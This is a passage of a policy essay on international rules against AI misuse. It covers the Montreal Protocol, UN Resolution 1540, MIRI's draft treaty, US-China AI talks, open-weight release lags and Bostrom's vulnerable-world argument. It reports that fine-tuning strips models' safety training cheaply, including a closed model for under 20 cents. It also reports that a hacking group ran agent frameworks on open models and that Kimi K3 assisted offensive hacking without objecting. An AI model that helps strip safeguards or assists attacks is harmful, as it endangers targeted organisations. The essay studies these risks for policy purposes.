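The protocol also guarded against starting too small. It could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. By the time the trade bans began, a holdout stood to lose most of the market. An AI agreement could copy this rule by requiring ratification by states with two-thirds of the world's AI chips. It could then start without China, but not without the United States, which has received about 72% of AI compute since 2022.

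Article 4 also required the parties to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the parties decided that this was not feasible. A ban on products made with AI from uncertified states would face the same problem, because the finished product seldom contains any trace of the model.

Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not ensure full compliance. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Scientists could detect the violation from other countries because CFC-11 collects in the atmosphere. A secret training run leaves no such evidence, so inspectors would have to rely on records of chips, electricity and customers.

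### An order from the Security Council

The Security Council can impose a rule on states that never agreed to it, because all UN members promise, on joining, to carry out its decisions. It did this with Resolution 1540 in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution forbids states to support non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw such attempts and to control the materials, equipment and technology involved.

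UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is the closest existing model for a universal rule against AI misuse, since it applies everywhere and concerns what private people and groups might do. It already requires states to prohibit terrorists from making biological weapons, with or without AI. It probably does not require states to control a general-purpose AI model that could help make such weapons. The resolution defines the technology it covers by reference to treaties and national control lists, and few of those mention AI models. The Council could pass a new resolution that names AI models explicitly.

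A binding Security Council resolution could be much quicker than negotiating a treaty and waiting for nearly 200 governments to ratify it. But a state can be legally bound and still do very little. A committee reviews what governments report about Resolution 1540 and connects those that need help with those that offer it, but it cannot punish anyone. The Council would have to agree on sanctions separately. The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto sanctions, as well as the original resolution.

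### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

The toughest of these plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. They mainly fear that such a system would escape human control, not that people would misuse it. But they argue that a halt would also reduce misuse, and that people who do not share their main fear might support it for that reason.

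Their case for including every country also applies to misuse. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Someone waiting for a model that could help with an attack would face roughly the same delays.

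Under the draft, the two countries would lead a coalition that located existing AI chips, tracked new ones and monitored how people used them. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and would pressure outsiders with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt dangerous projects. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join willingly once they understand the risks, or in return for security and access to AI infrastructure.

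A narrower agreement against misuse could use the same chip monitoring and pressure on outsiders, but the computing thresholds would suit it less well. The limit on unmonitored chips is strict enough to prevent secret frontier training. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. But someone can alter a published model for misuse with much less computation. By the rule of thumb used earlier for SK Telecom's model, retraining that model on 10 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one five-thousandth of the 10²² that requires approval.

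The draft also lets people keep using existing models that its drafters consider safe. That makes sense if the danger is a future superintelligence, but some models that are already public may contribute to misuse. The draft's ban on research that would advance AI towards superintelligence is much broader than an agreement against misuse would need.

Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. A version limited to licensing the most capable models would require less of them, but the same two governments would still have to lead it.

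### A small host and a great power

Two invented countries show where each method works. Marenia has three million people and one large data centre, where a foreign company rents 20,000 American-designed chips to anyone who pays. Its government earns $200 million a year from the site and has no rules on AI training. Oskaria is a great power with a permanent seat on the Security Council. It makes most of its own chips, and its companies publish some of the world's most capable models.

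| Method | Marenia | Oskaria |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty without penalties | Binds it only if it joins | Binds it only if it joins |
| Certification and trade bans | Threaten its chips and its customers | Do little to free weights and invite retaliation |
| Technical help and access to AI | Useful, especially if it lacks staff | Offer little that it needs |
| Security Council resolution | Binds it, though it may not enforce the rules | It can use its veto |
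| Coalition on the MIRI model | Puts it under heavy pressure | Works only if it helps to lead |

Marenia would probably accept the rules. If a tenth of the data centre's customers, by revenue, could not get a licence, turning them away would cost the government about $20 million a year, while losing its supply of chips would eventually cost it the whole $200 million. Other states could also pay Marenia the $20 million, though its neighbours might then ask for the same.

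Withholding new chips would take time to have an effect, but other governments could act faster through the company that owns the data centre. If that company has its headquarters in a certified state, its home government does not need Marenia's permission to order it to check its customers. The American licensing rule of 16 November uses similar leverage. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that it took effect three days later. A government could use such licences to require safety checks.

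Oskaria could resist nearly all of this. An import ban would do little against a company that gives its model weights away. Certified states could forbid products built on those weights, but that would hurt many of their own companies. A ban on everything built on Alibaba's Qwen, for instance, would hit the Emirati model K2-Think and Singapore's national model. Oskaria could also retaliate by banning exports to the certified states. If the coalition used force to disrupt Oskaria's AI projects, that might start a war.

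Certified states could not stop the next release, but they could still limit some of the damage from Oskaria's policy. They could slow its developers by denying it the best chips, and they could stop foreign developers from moving there with their hardware.

The remaining option is a bargain. Trager and colleagues observe that the permanent members of the Security Council share some interests, including preventing small groups from using open models to threaten them. Criminals who download models from Oskaria's companies could attack Oskaria's hospitals and banks. China's ministry gave a similar reason for its draft export controls, citing attack tools and non-state actors. If Oskaria's government came to believe that a capability was too dangerous to publish, it might restrict the release out of self-interest, especially if it knew that rival powers would do the same.

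Other states could also offer Oskaria something in return, as in the model of Caparrós and Finus, where payments make agreement possible between states that value protection differently. The obvious offer is better chips, if Oskaria's own are inferior. According to Head Topics, Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, although he did not connect this with limits on open models. But better chips would help Oskaria's companies train stronger models, so the harm would be greater if they later went back to publishing them.

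### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not yet about anything like that bargain. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither announcement defines an incident or mentions limits on training or publishing models.

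Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought the channel could cover deliberate attacks with AI as well as accidents. It might therefore help contain an attack already under way, but it would not keep the attacker from getting the model.

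The next exchange was due in November. Shortly beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover sharing testing methods as well as a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could matter more for misuse than the alert channel. If the two governments measured a model's hacking skills in the same way, they could agree more easily on which models were too dangerous to publish, and each could check whether the other's companies were keeping to a limit.

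Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement Bessent described covers military use and would not affect a criminal with a downloaded model. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

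Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. An international body that certified American law would presumably count as such regulation. Without the United States, the IAIO's members would lack their strongest source of leverage, the supply of chips.

The United Nations has created two bodies that include far more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities and risks, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can only inform governments, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. The General Assembly itself can only recommend common rules to states. The proposed AI protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention could be binding, but only on the states that ratified it.

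In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. He presented it as a way to coordinate AI governance and share the technology more widely, particularly with developing countries. His proposal set no limits on what members could train or publish. A charter could add binding duties, but only for members, and an organisation that attracts countries by promising them access to Chinese models would be unlikely to restrict the release of those models.

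The binding measures of autumn 2026 were national, such as China's registration duty and the American licensing rule. Head Topics reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in response to the American rule two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

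## Do open weights make universal coverage pointless?

Even if every government agreed to control the release of dangerous AI models, people all over the world would still have copies of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and no inspector could find them all. Critics of universal rules conclude that governments would be trying to restrict something the public already has.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

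A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban customers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that this loss is permanent.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection once the weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an AISI finding that people can remove such safeguards in minutes. Some models hardly refuse in the first place. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking tasks without objecting.

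Altering a model is also far cheaper than training one. Retraining SK Telecom's model on 10 million tokens would take a millionth as much computation as the original training, so the chip time would cost $5 to $8 instead of $5 million to $8 million. Preparing the text and finding machines that can hold the model would add to the cost, but the total would still be tiny compared with that of the original training.

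Licence terms don't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military had used Meta's open models, although Meta's licence forbade military use.

### Hackers with DeepSeek

There is already evidence that hackers use these models. On 29 October 2026 CrowdStrike reported on a China-linked hacking group it calls Vapor Panda. According to the company, as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, the group attacked more than 200 organisations from 17 October, including foreign ministries, semiconductor companies and telecommunications providers. CrowdStrike saw attacks in at least 14 countries within 11 days.

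The group used ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an attack among several AI agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

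The number of successful attacks is less clear. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations' systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told another outlet that about 140 targets had been compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

The campaign shows that hackers can use a Chinese model to attack many targets at once, but it is weaker evidence that open weights made this possible. ARTEX can also work with models that companies run as online services, and it isn't clear whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek on its own machines. If it used a hosted copy, the host could have cut off the group's access. The group was also experienced. It had been active since 2021, and a person directed the agents throughout. ARTEX helped skilled hackers work faster rather than giving novices skills they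 lacked.

An attack on South Korean financial companies is closer to the misuse that universal rules are meant to prevent. CrowdStrike reports on its *Counter Adversary Operations* page that the attacker used ARTEX and stole data. It thinks the attacker was probably one person in China rather than a group working for a state.

NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, according to TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. TeamT5 could not always identify which model the hackers used, and other things may have changed over the same period. It says hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful, cheap and does not readily refuse requests. But some hackers also used closed American models, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's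 Claude Code, so keeping weights private does not prevent all misuse.

Cost probably matters a lot. One of Vapor Panda's attacks used about 1.4 billion tokens of input. AISI estimated that a test using 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek and $1,190 with Opus, although the actual costs would depend on the mix of input and output tokens.

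ARTEX shows why publication is hard to reverse. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

### Published models and future ones

The objection holds for models whose weights developers have already published, because no rule on release can take them out of circulation. But a government can still forbid the publication of future models, since before each release there is a period when only the developer has the weights.

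China's draft export controls make the same distinction by exempting weights that are already public. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as Beijing's way of showing that it could stop the release of open models, though it isn't doing so.

A rule on future releases is useful only if a new model can cause harm that published models cannot. The rule can therefore cover fewer states at first, because the national projects in the CNAS index are still behind Kimi K3. But if the leading developers stopped publishing, the best open model would stay the same while these projects improved. The rule would have to cover each project's country before the project overtook Kimi K3.

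If the best open model were four months behind closed models when the rule began, and nobody published a better open model, it would be 16 months behind a year later.

Published models could still become more dangerous as people find better ways to use them. ARTEX made DeepSeek more useful for hacking without changing the weights. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open models can do, because its testers did not try to get the best possible performance from them. A ban on new releases would therefore slow the growth of misuse but not stop it.

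### Four months behind, or seven

How much a rule can achieve depends partly on the release lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For an earlier period, it estimated a lag of three months and 7 points.

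These figures are very uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a little below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. But the error range for Kimi K2.6 is about 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. An average over several models is more reliable than any single comparison.

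The index also measures general ability, so a high score does not show that a model is good at anything dangerous. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which open models were about seven months behind.

AISI tested models' hacking ability directly, in two ways. In the first, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from work that a data analyst might manage to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

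AISI also put the models into simulated company networks and measured how far they got through a long attack without human help. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and the networks lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

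Together the two tests give AISI's range of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. Its results apply only to hacking, not to other threats such as biological weapons.

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found longer lags. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, as AISI did for its short tasks. Those two models were released little more than four months apart, so part of the difference may come from how the testers count the lag.

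Past lags may also be a poor guide to the next one. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match these two. A lag of four to seven months would put the release of an equally capable open model between August and November. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking despite its success at coding, although it beat GLM-5.2. This suggests that a hacker could not have replaced Mythos 5 with GLM-5.2 when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June.

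### A new hacking capability in March 2027

To see what a rule on release could change, suppose that on 1 March 2027 a closed American model becomes the first that can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. The leading Chinese developers match it four to seven months later. Developers outside the United States and China need another ten months to two years, the range estimated earlier for a developer with SK Telecom's budget.

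| Rule on release | First open-weight model with the capability |
|---|---|
| None | July to October 2027 |
| Binds every state from January 2028 | July to October 2027 |
| Binds the United States and China from January 2027 | May 2028 to October 2029 |
| Binds every state that could host the training from January 2027 | No lawful release |

The universal rule that takes effect in January 2028 does nothing about this capability, because the weights are already public by then. The two-state rule that takes effect in January 2027 delays the capability's release by ten months to two years. For any particular capability, an early rule that covers a few states can therefore be more useful than a late one that covers them all.

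Governments that started negotiating in March could not expect to finish by July. The UN Convention against Cybercrime had only three ratifications almost two years after its adoption. Governments would need a rule already in force that applied as soon as an agreed test showed that a model had dangerous abilities. Even then, the rule in the last row would not stop someone from stealing the closed model's weights or training a similar model in secret.

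Governments could also lengthen the lag by limiting who can use the closed model, which would make it harder for other developers to train on its answers.

### Downloads, data centres and chips

Some control remains after publication. In the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, also in Lawfare, ask what a ban on open models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A government might try to act through the sites that distribute weights, the companies that rent out computers, or the supply of chips.

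Most developers publish on Hugging Face, an American website. An article in War on the Rocks urges Congress to extend software liability law to the distribution of AI models, because nobody is currently responsible for harm from hosting or publishing weights. Lawfare cites reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

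Liability might lead a site to test new models before distributing them, which would help with future releases. Removing an old model would achieve much less, because people could easily share it through other sites. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about three hours. A platform would also have to find all the altered versions, and a popular model can have many. About 40% of the new models on Hugging Face that build on an existing one are based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to National Law Review.

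Running such a large model is harder than downloading it. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 18 of them. That is just above the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep outside a monitored site. At the price their draft implies, about $31,000 each, 18 chips would cost roughly $560,000. Someone willing to accept a very slow model could use fewer chips by keeping most of the weights in ordinary computer memory.

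High running costs may already be protecting some potential victims. TeamT5 had not recorded any attack that used Kimi K3, and its researchers believe the model is too expensive for hackers to run.

But a criminal could rent the chips instead of buying them. Renting 18 at $3 an hour each would cost about $1,300 a day, so cloud companies are the most useful remaining place to stop misuse of the largest models. They could check who their customers are and cut off anyone the police identify. The American rule of November 2026 covers large rentals of computing power to Chinese firms, and 18 chips is a very small order. A rule that covered orders this small would affect a great many ordinary businesses, and a cloud company can't always tell what a customer is running.

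The protection that high costs provide is also temporary. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the original model behind ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Other estimates put the price drop at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If the cost of running a model as capable as Kimi K3 fell tenfold a year, a day's use would cost about $13 after two years. Many less capable models already run on home computers.

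### Controls built into the chip

Gomes would put the controls in the hardware. Under a proposal called FlexHEG, chip makers would add a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The chip could prove, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about the model. Owners might have to renew a licence periodically, and a chip with an expired licence would slow down or stop.

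Gomes argues that such a system could be effective without covering every chip. If all new AI chips had the controls, older ones would gradually become a smaller part of the world's supply, much as old equipment did under the Montreal Protocol. This works better for controlling training than for preventing misuse, because frontier developers want new chips, while someone altering or running a published model can use a few old ones for years.

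Compute thresholds raise a similar problem. Gomes criticises the EU's AI Act because the changes that remove a model's safeguards take too little computation to trigger the Act's duties. But one of Gomes's proposed rules for the chips is to record only training runs above a set threshold, which would miss the same changes. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would mean monitoring an enormous amount of harmless work.

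### Safeguards that survive publication

If a developer could publish a model that nobody could make dangerous, it would matter much less which governments allowed publication. Researchers have tried two main approaches to building such a model.

One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and performed no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, even after retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times the amount that had defeated safeguards added after training.

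That is a good result, but a determined group could go further. By the rule of thumb used earlier, retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could do in around nine hours. The main obstacle is getting the text. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information if someone supplied it alongside the question, for instance through a search tool. Their models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, so the results may not apply to a model that large.

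Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a useful general model, but hacking depends on the programming skills that customers want. This limited what Tencent and Moonshot could achieve when they reduced the hacking ability of their newest models.

The other approach is to train the model so that its safeguards resist removal. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, which withstood hundreds of steps of retraining in their own tests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later found that small changes to the retraining could defeat such safeguards. Özcan and colleagues call these techniques promising but early-stage. For now, neither approach gives a government good reason to treat a dangerous model as safe to publish.

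### Would restriction make misuse harder to see?

Some researchers think restricting open models could make people less safe. Gomes's "open-weight paradox" is that people who lose access to open models do not stop using AI. They may turn to unofficial copies, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or move to suppliers outside Western rules. Governments then know less about what these users are doing.

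Gomes's evidence comes from other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. People do evade restrictions, but employees who secretly use a chatbot at work want a useful tool that they can easily find elsewhere. They could not switch if no comparable model were available anywhere. The paradox is therefore a stronger argument against a ban in one country than against a rule that covers all the leading developers.

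Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable. Qi and colleagues removed the safety training of a closed OpenAI model for less than 20 cents, through a service that lets customers adapt the model. But OpenAI could screen what customers do with that service or shut it down, and nobody can do either for weights on a private computer.

The argument is stronger for countries that cannot train their own models, because they can adapt an open model to local languages and keep their data in the country. Gomes does not object to every restriction, and expects less evasion if governments also offer affordable access through monitored data centres. A rule limited to the few most dangerous models would still let these countries use most of the models they use now.

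Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers. Developers would still publish low-risk models freely, but they would give more dangerous models only to approved researchers, or let people use them in a controlled environment without access to the weights. This would preserve many of the benefits of openness. The controlled environment is safer because if even a few hundred researchers have the weights, any of them could cause a leak.

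Tiered release also needs common standards, and it depends on wide coverage as much as a ban does. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company said might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek published R1's weights with few restrictions, although the model scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Still, a developer that moves a model into a stricter tier protects nobody if a competitor publishes an equivalent model.

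Another argument is that rival governments can check open models more easily. American and British officials do not need Beijing's permission to test a Chinese model that anyone can download. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. Chinese officials cannot examine the weights of Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models this way, so they have to trust American claims about them.

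Testing published weights is useful for comparing models that are already public, but a government that finds a dangerous capability this way has found it too late. Such testing also doesn't cover unreleased models. Two rival governments could get most of the benefit by letting each other's experts test a model at a secure site before release. They might refuse for fear of exposing trade secrets, which is also why Trager and colleagues did not want international inspectors in the leading companies.

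### From GLM-5.2 to models nobody has built

A universal rule on release would come too late for models no more capable than GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3, because adding another hundred states to a treaty on publication would not take these models away from anyone. Governments can still prosecute people who misuse them, and cloud companies can refuse to run the largest ones for suspicious customers.

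A rule could delay the spread of a dangerous capability that closed models have and open ones still lack. Mythos Preview's hacking ability may be an example, if no open model has matched it yet. On the assumptions above, a rule that bound the United States and China could delay its spread by ten months to two years, and defenders could use that time to repair vulnerable systems. The delay would last longer only if other states joined during that time.

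Lasting prevention is most plausible for capabilities that no model has yet and that are very expensive to create. If only a few states can host the training, and all of them forbid release before anyone develops the capability, people who want to misuse it would have to steal the weights. But training costs are falling, and on the earlier assumptions, it would take only about two and a half to six years before almost any state could host the training of a $1 billion capability. The rule would then have to bind nearly all states, including many that have no developer worth regulating today.

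## What would universal coverage cost, and could defence replace it?

Binding nearly every state to rules against AI misuse might be worth great sacrifices if a single gap could let somebody kill millions of people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what closing every such gap might require.

### A nuclear bomb from household materials

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

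Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. If the United States had closed its physics departments, some of the dismissed researchers would have guessed why. No government could have collected all the glass and batteries people already owned. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom hypothesises that some future technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population,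 or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. Even Marenia, the imaginary country of three million people, would have about three such people. Bostrom says that if each of them could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to prevent it.

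Persuading people not to attack would not reduce the risk much. Suppose the number of attackers needed to cause a disaster is somewhere between one and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then lower the chance of disaster by only about six percentage points.

Bostrom illustrates what reliable policing might involve by imagining that everyone wears a device around the neck fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person, this would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which he puts at less than 1% of world GDP. Because a dangerous discovery might spread within days, governments would have to build the system beforehand, although they could leave it mostly switched off.

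This case for watching everybody applies to AI only if a model as dangerous as the imaginary bomb has already spread. Until then, training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it happens in a limited number of data centres that governments can watch. The thought experiment therefore supports acting before such a model is published more than it supports a worldwide police system now.

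### The dangers of a government with no rivals

Bostrom concedes that such powers could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, people might never again be able to try an alternative. He suggests technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of the system, but he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

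The economist Robin Hanson (2018) objects in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* that anyone looking for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new harms. He had not seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive, and he quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage they do. He also worries that policies designed for extreme but unlikely cases will be bad policies. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he adds that a world government might be competent but have bad values.

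The lack of a trend is some evidence against urgency, but a new technology can break a trend. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. But the possibility of a broken trend could justify precautions against almost any imagined invention, so it cannot show how much liberty to give up. For AI, governments can at least test what a new model can do before its developer publishes it.

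The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Governments have carried out some of the worst mass killings. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. To stay in power, a world government would have reason to crush dissent, block inventions that might create rivals and develop dangerous weapons of its own. The essay also argues that a more powerful government probably wouldn't use its power well, since existing states often subsidise pollution that they could tax.

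The essay's alternative is faster technological progress. If each dangerous invention has an antidote, such as a cheap vaccine, then doubling the speed of progress halves the wait between the invention and its antidote. But factories and hospitals may not speed up as much as research does, and an attacker may need only a week. A reply posted under the essay points out that Bostrom himself acknowledges the dangers of totalitarianism.

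Surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to catch. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people. His main example is from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a character invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. Because that example is fictional, the size of any such effect is unknown.

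### What grows with coverage and what grows with strictness

Universal AI rules could be as mild as requiring developers everywhere to report their largest training runs. They would not need to make people wear cameras around their necks. The burden of a rule depends on how many states it covers and how much it forbids.

| Cost | If the rule covers more states | If the rule is stricter |
|---|---|---|
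| Intrusive monitoring | More governments gain powers to watch AI users | Inspectors move from large data centres to small ones, then to private computers |
| Power for whoever writes the standard | Fewer people live outside its reach | More decisions need its approval |
| Lost research and access | Fewer foreign suppliers remain | More useful models become unavailable |
| A mistaken standard | Fewer states can try something better | Each mistake does more harm |

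How much monitoring and loss of access the rules cause depends mostly on how strict they are. A register of data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips would affect few people, but a register of everyone who rents enough chips to run Kimi K3 would include many ordinary businesses. It also matters which countries the rules cover, because a list of everyone who rents AI chips may be harmless in one country and useful to the secret police in another.

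Monitoring also becomes more intrusive as the cost of a dangerous capability falls. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar point about government power in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments trying to stop a capability from spreading may begin by controlling chips, then license open models, and later restrict online access or even the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of controls to say where they would stop. The request is fair, but a government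 can stop at the first step, and many export controls have stayed narrow.

Lost access would probably hurt poorer states most, because they are least able to train their own models. Developers had built at least 100,000 models on Meta's open Llama series, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. A model would no longer be open if its developer had to check the identity of everyone who downloaded it. Just Security prefers tiered release, as Özcan and colleagues do. Under a universal tiered-release rule, a laboratory in Kenya could still use most open models, but somebody would have to decide which Kenyan researchers could have the riskiest ones.

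If the United States and China wrote the standard, poorer states would also have little say in it. Poorer states already make a similar complaint about FATF. A government that dislikes one country's rule can buy from another country, but a rule that binds everyone would remove that option.

Wider coverage also raises the chance that a mistaken ban applies worldwide. Suppose ten groups of states write separate rules, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly banning a useful kind of model. The chance that all ten ban it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share a single rule with the same error rate, the chance is 20%. However, separate decisions make it more likely that someone releases a dangerous model, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

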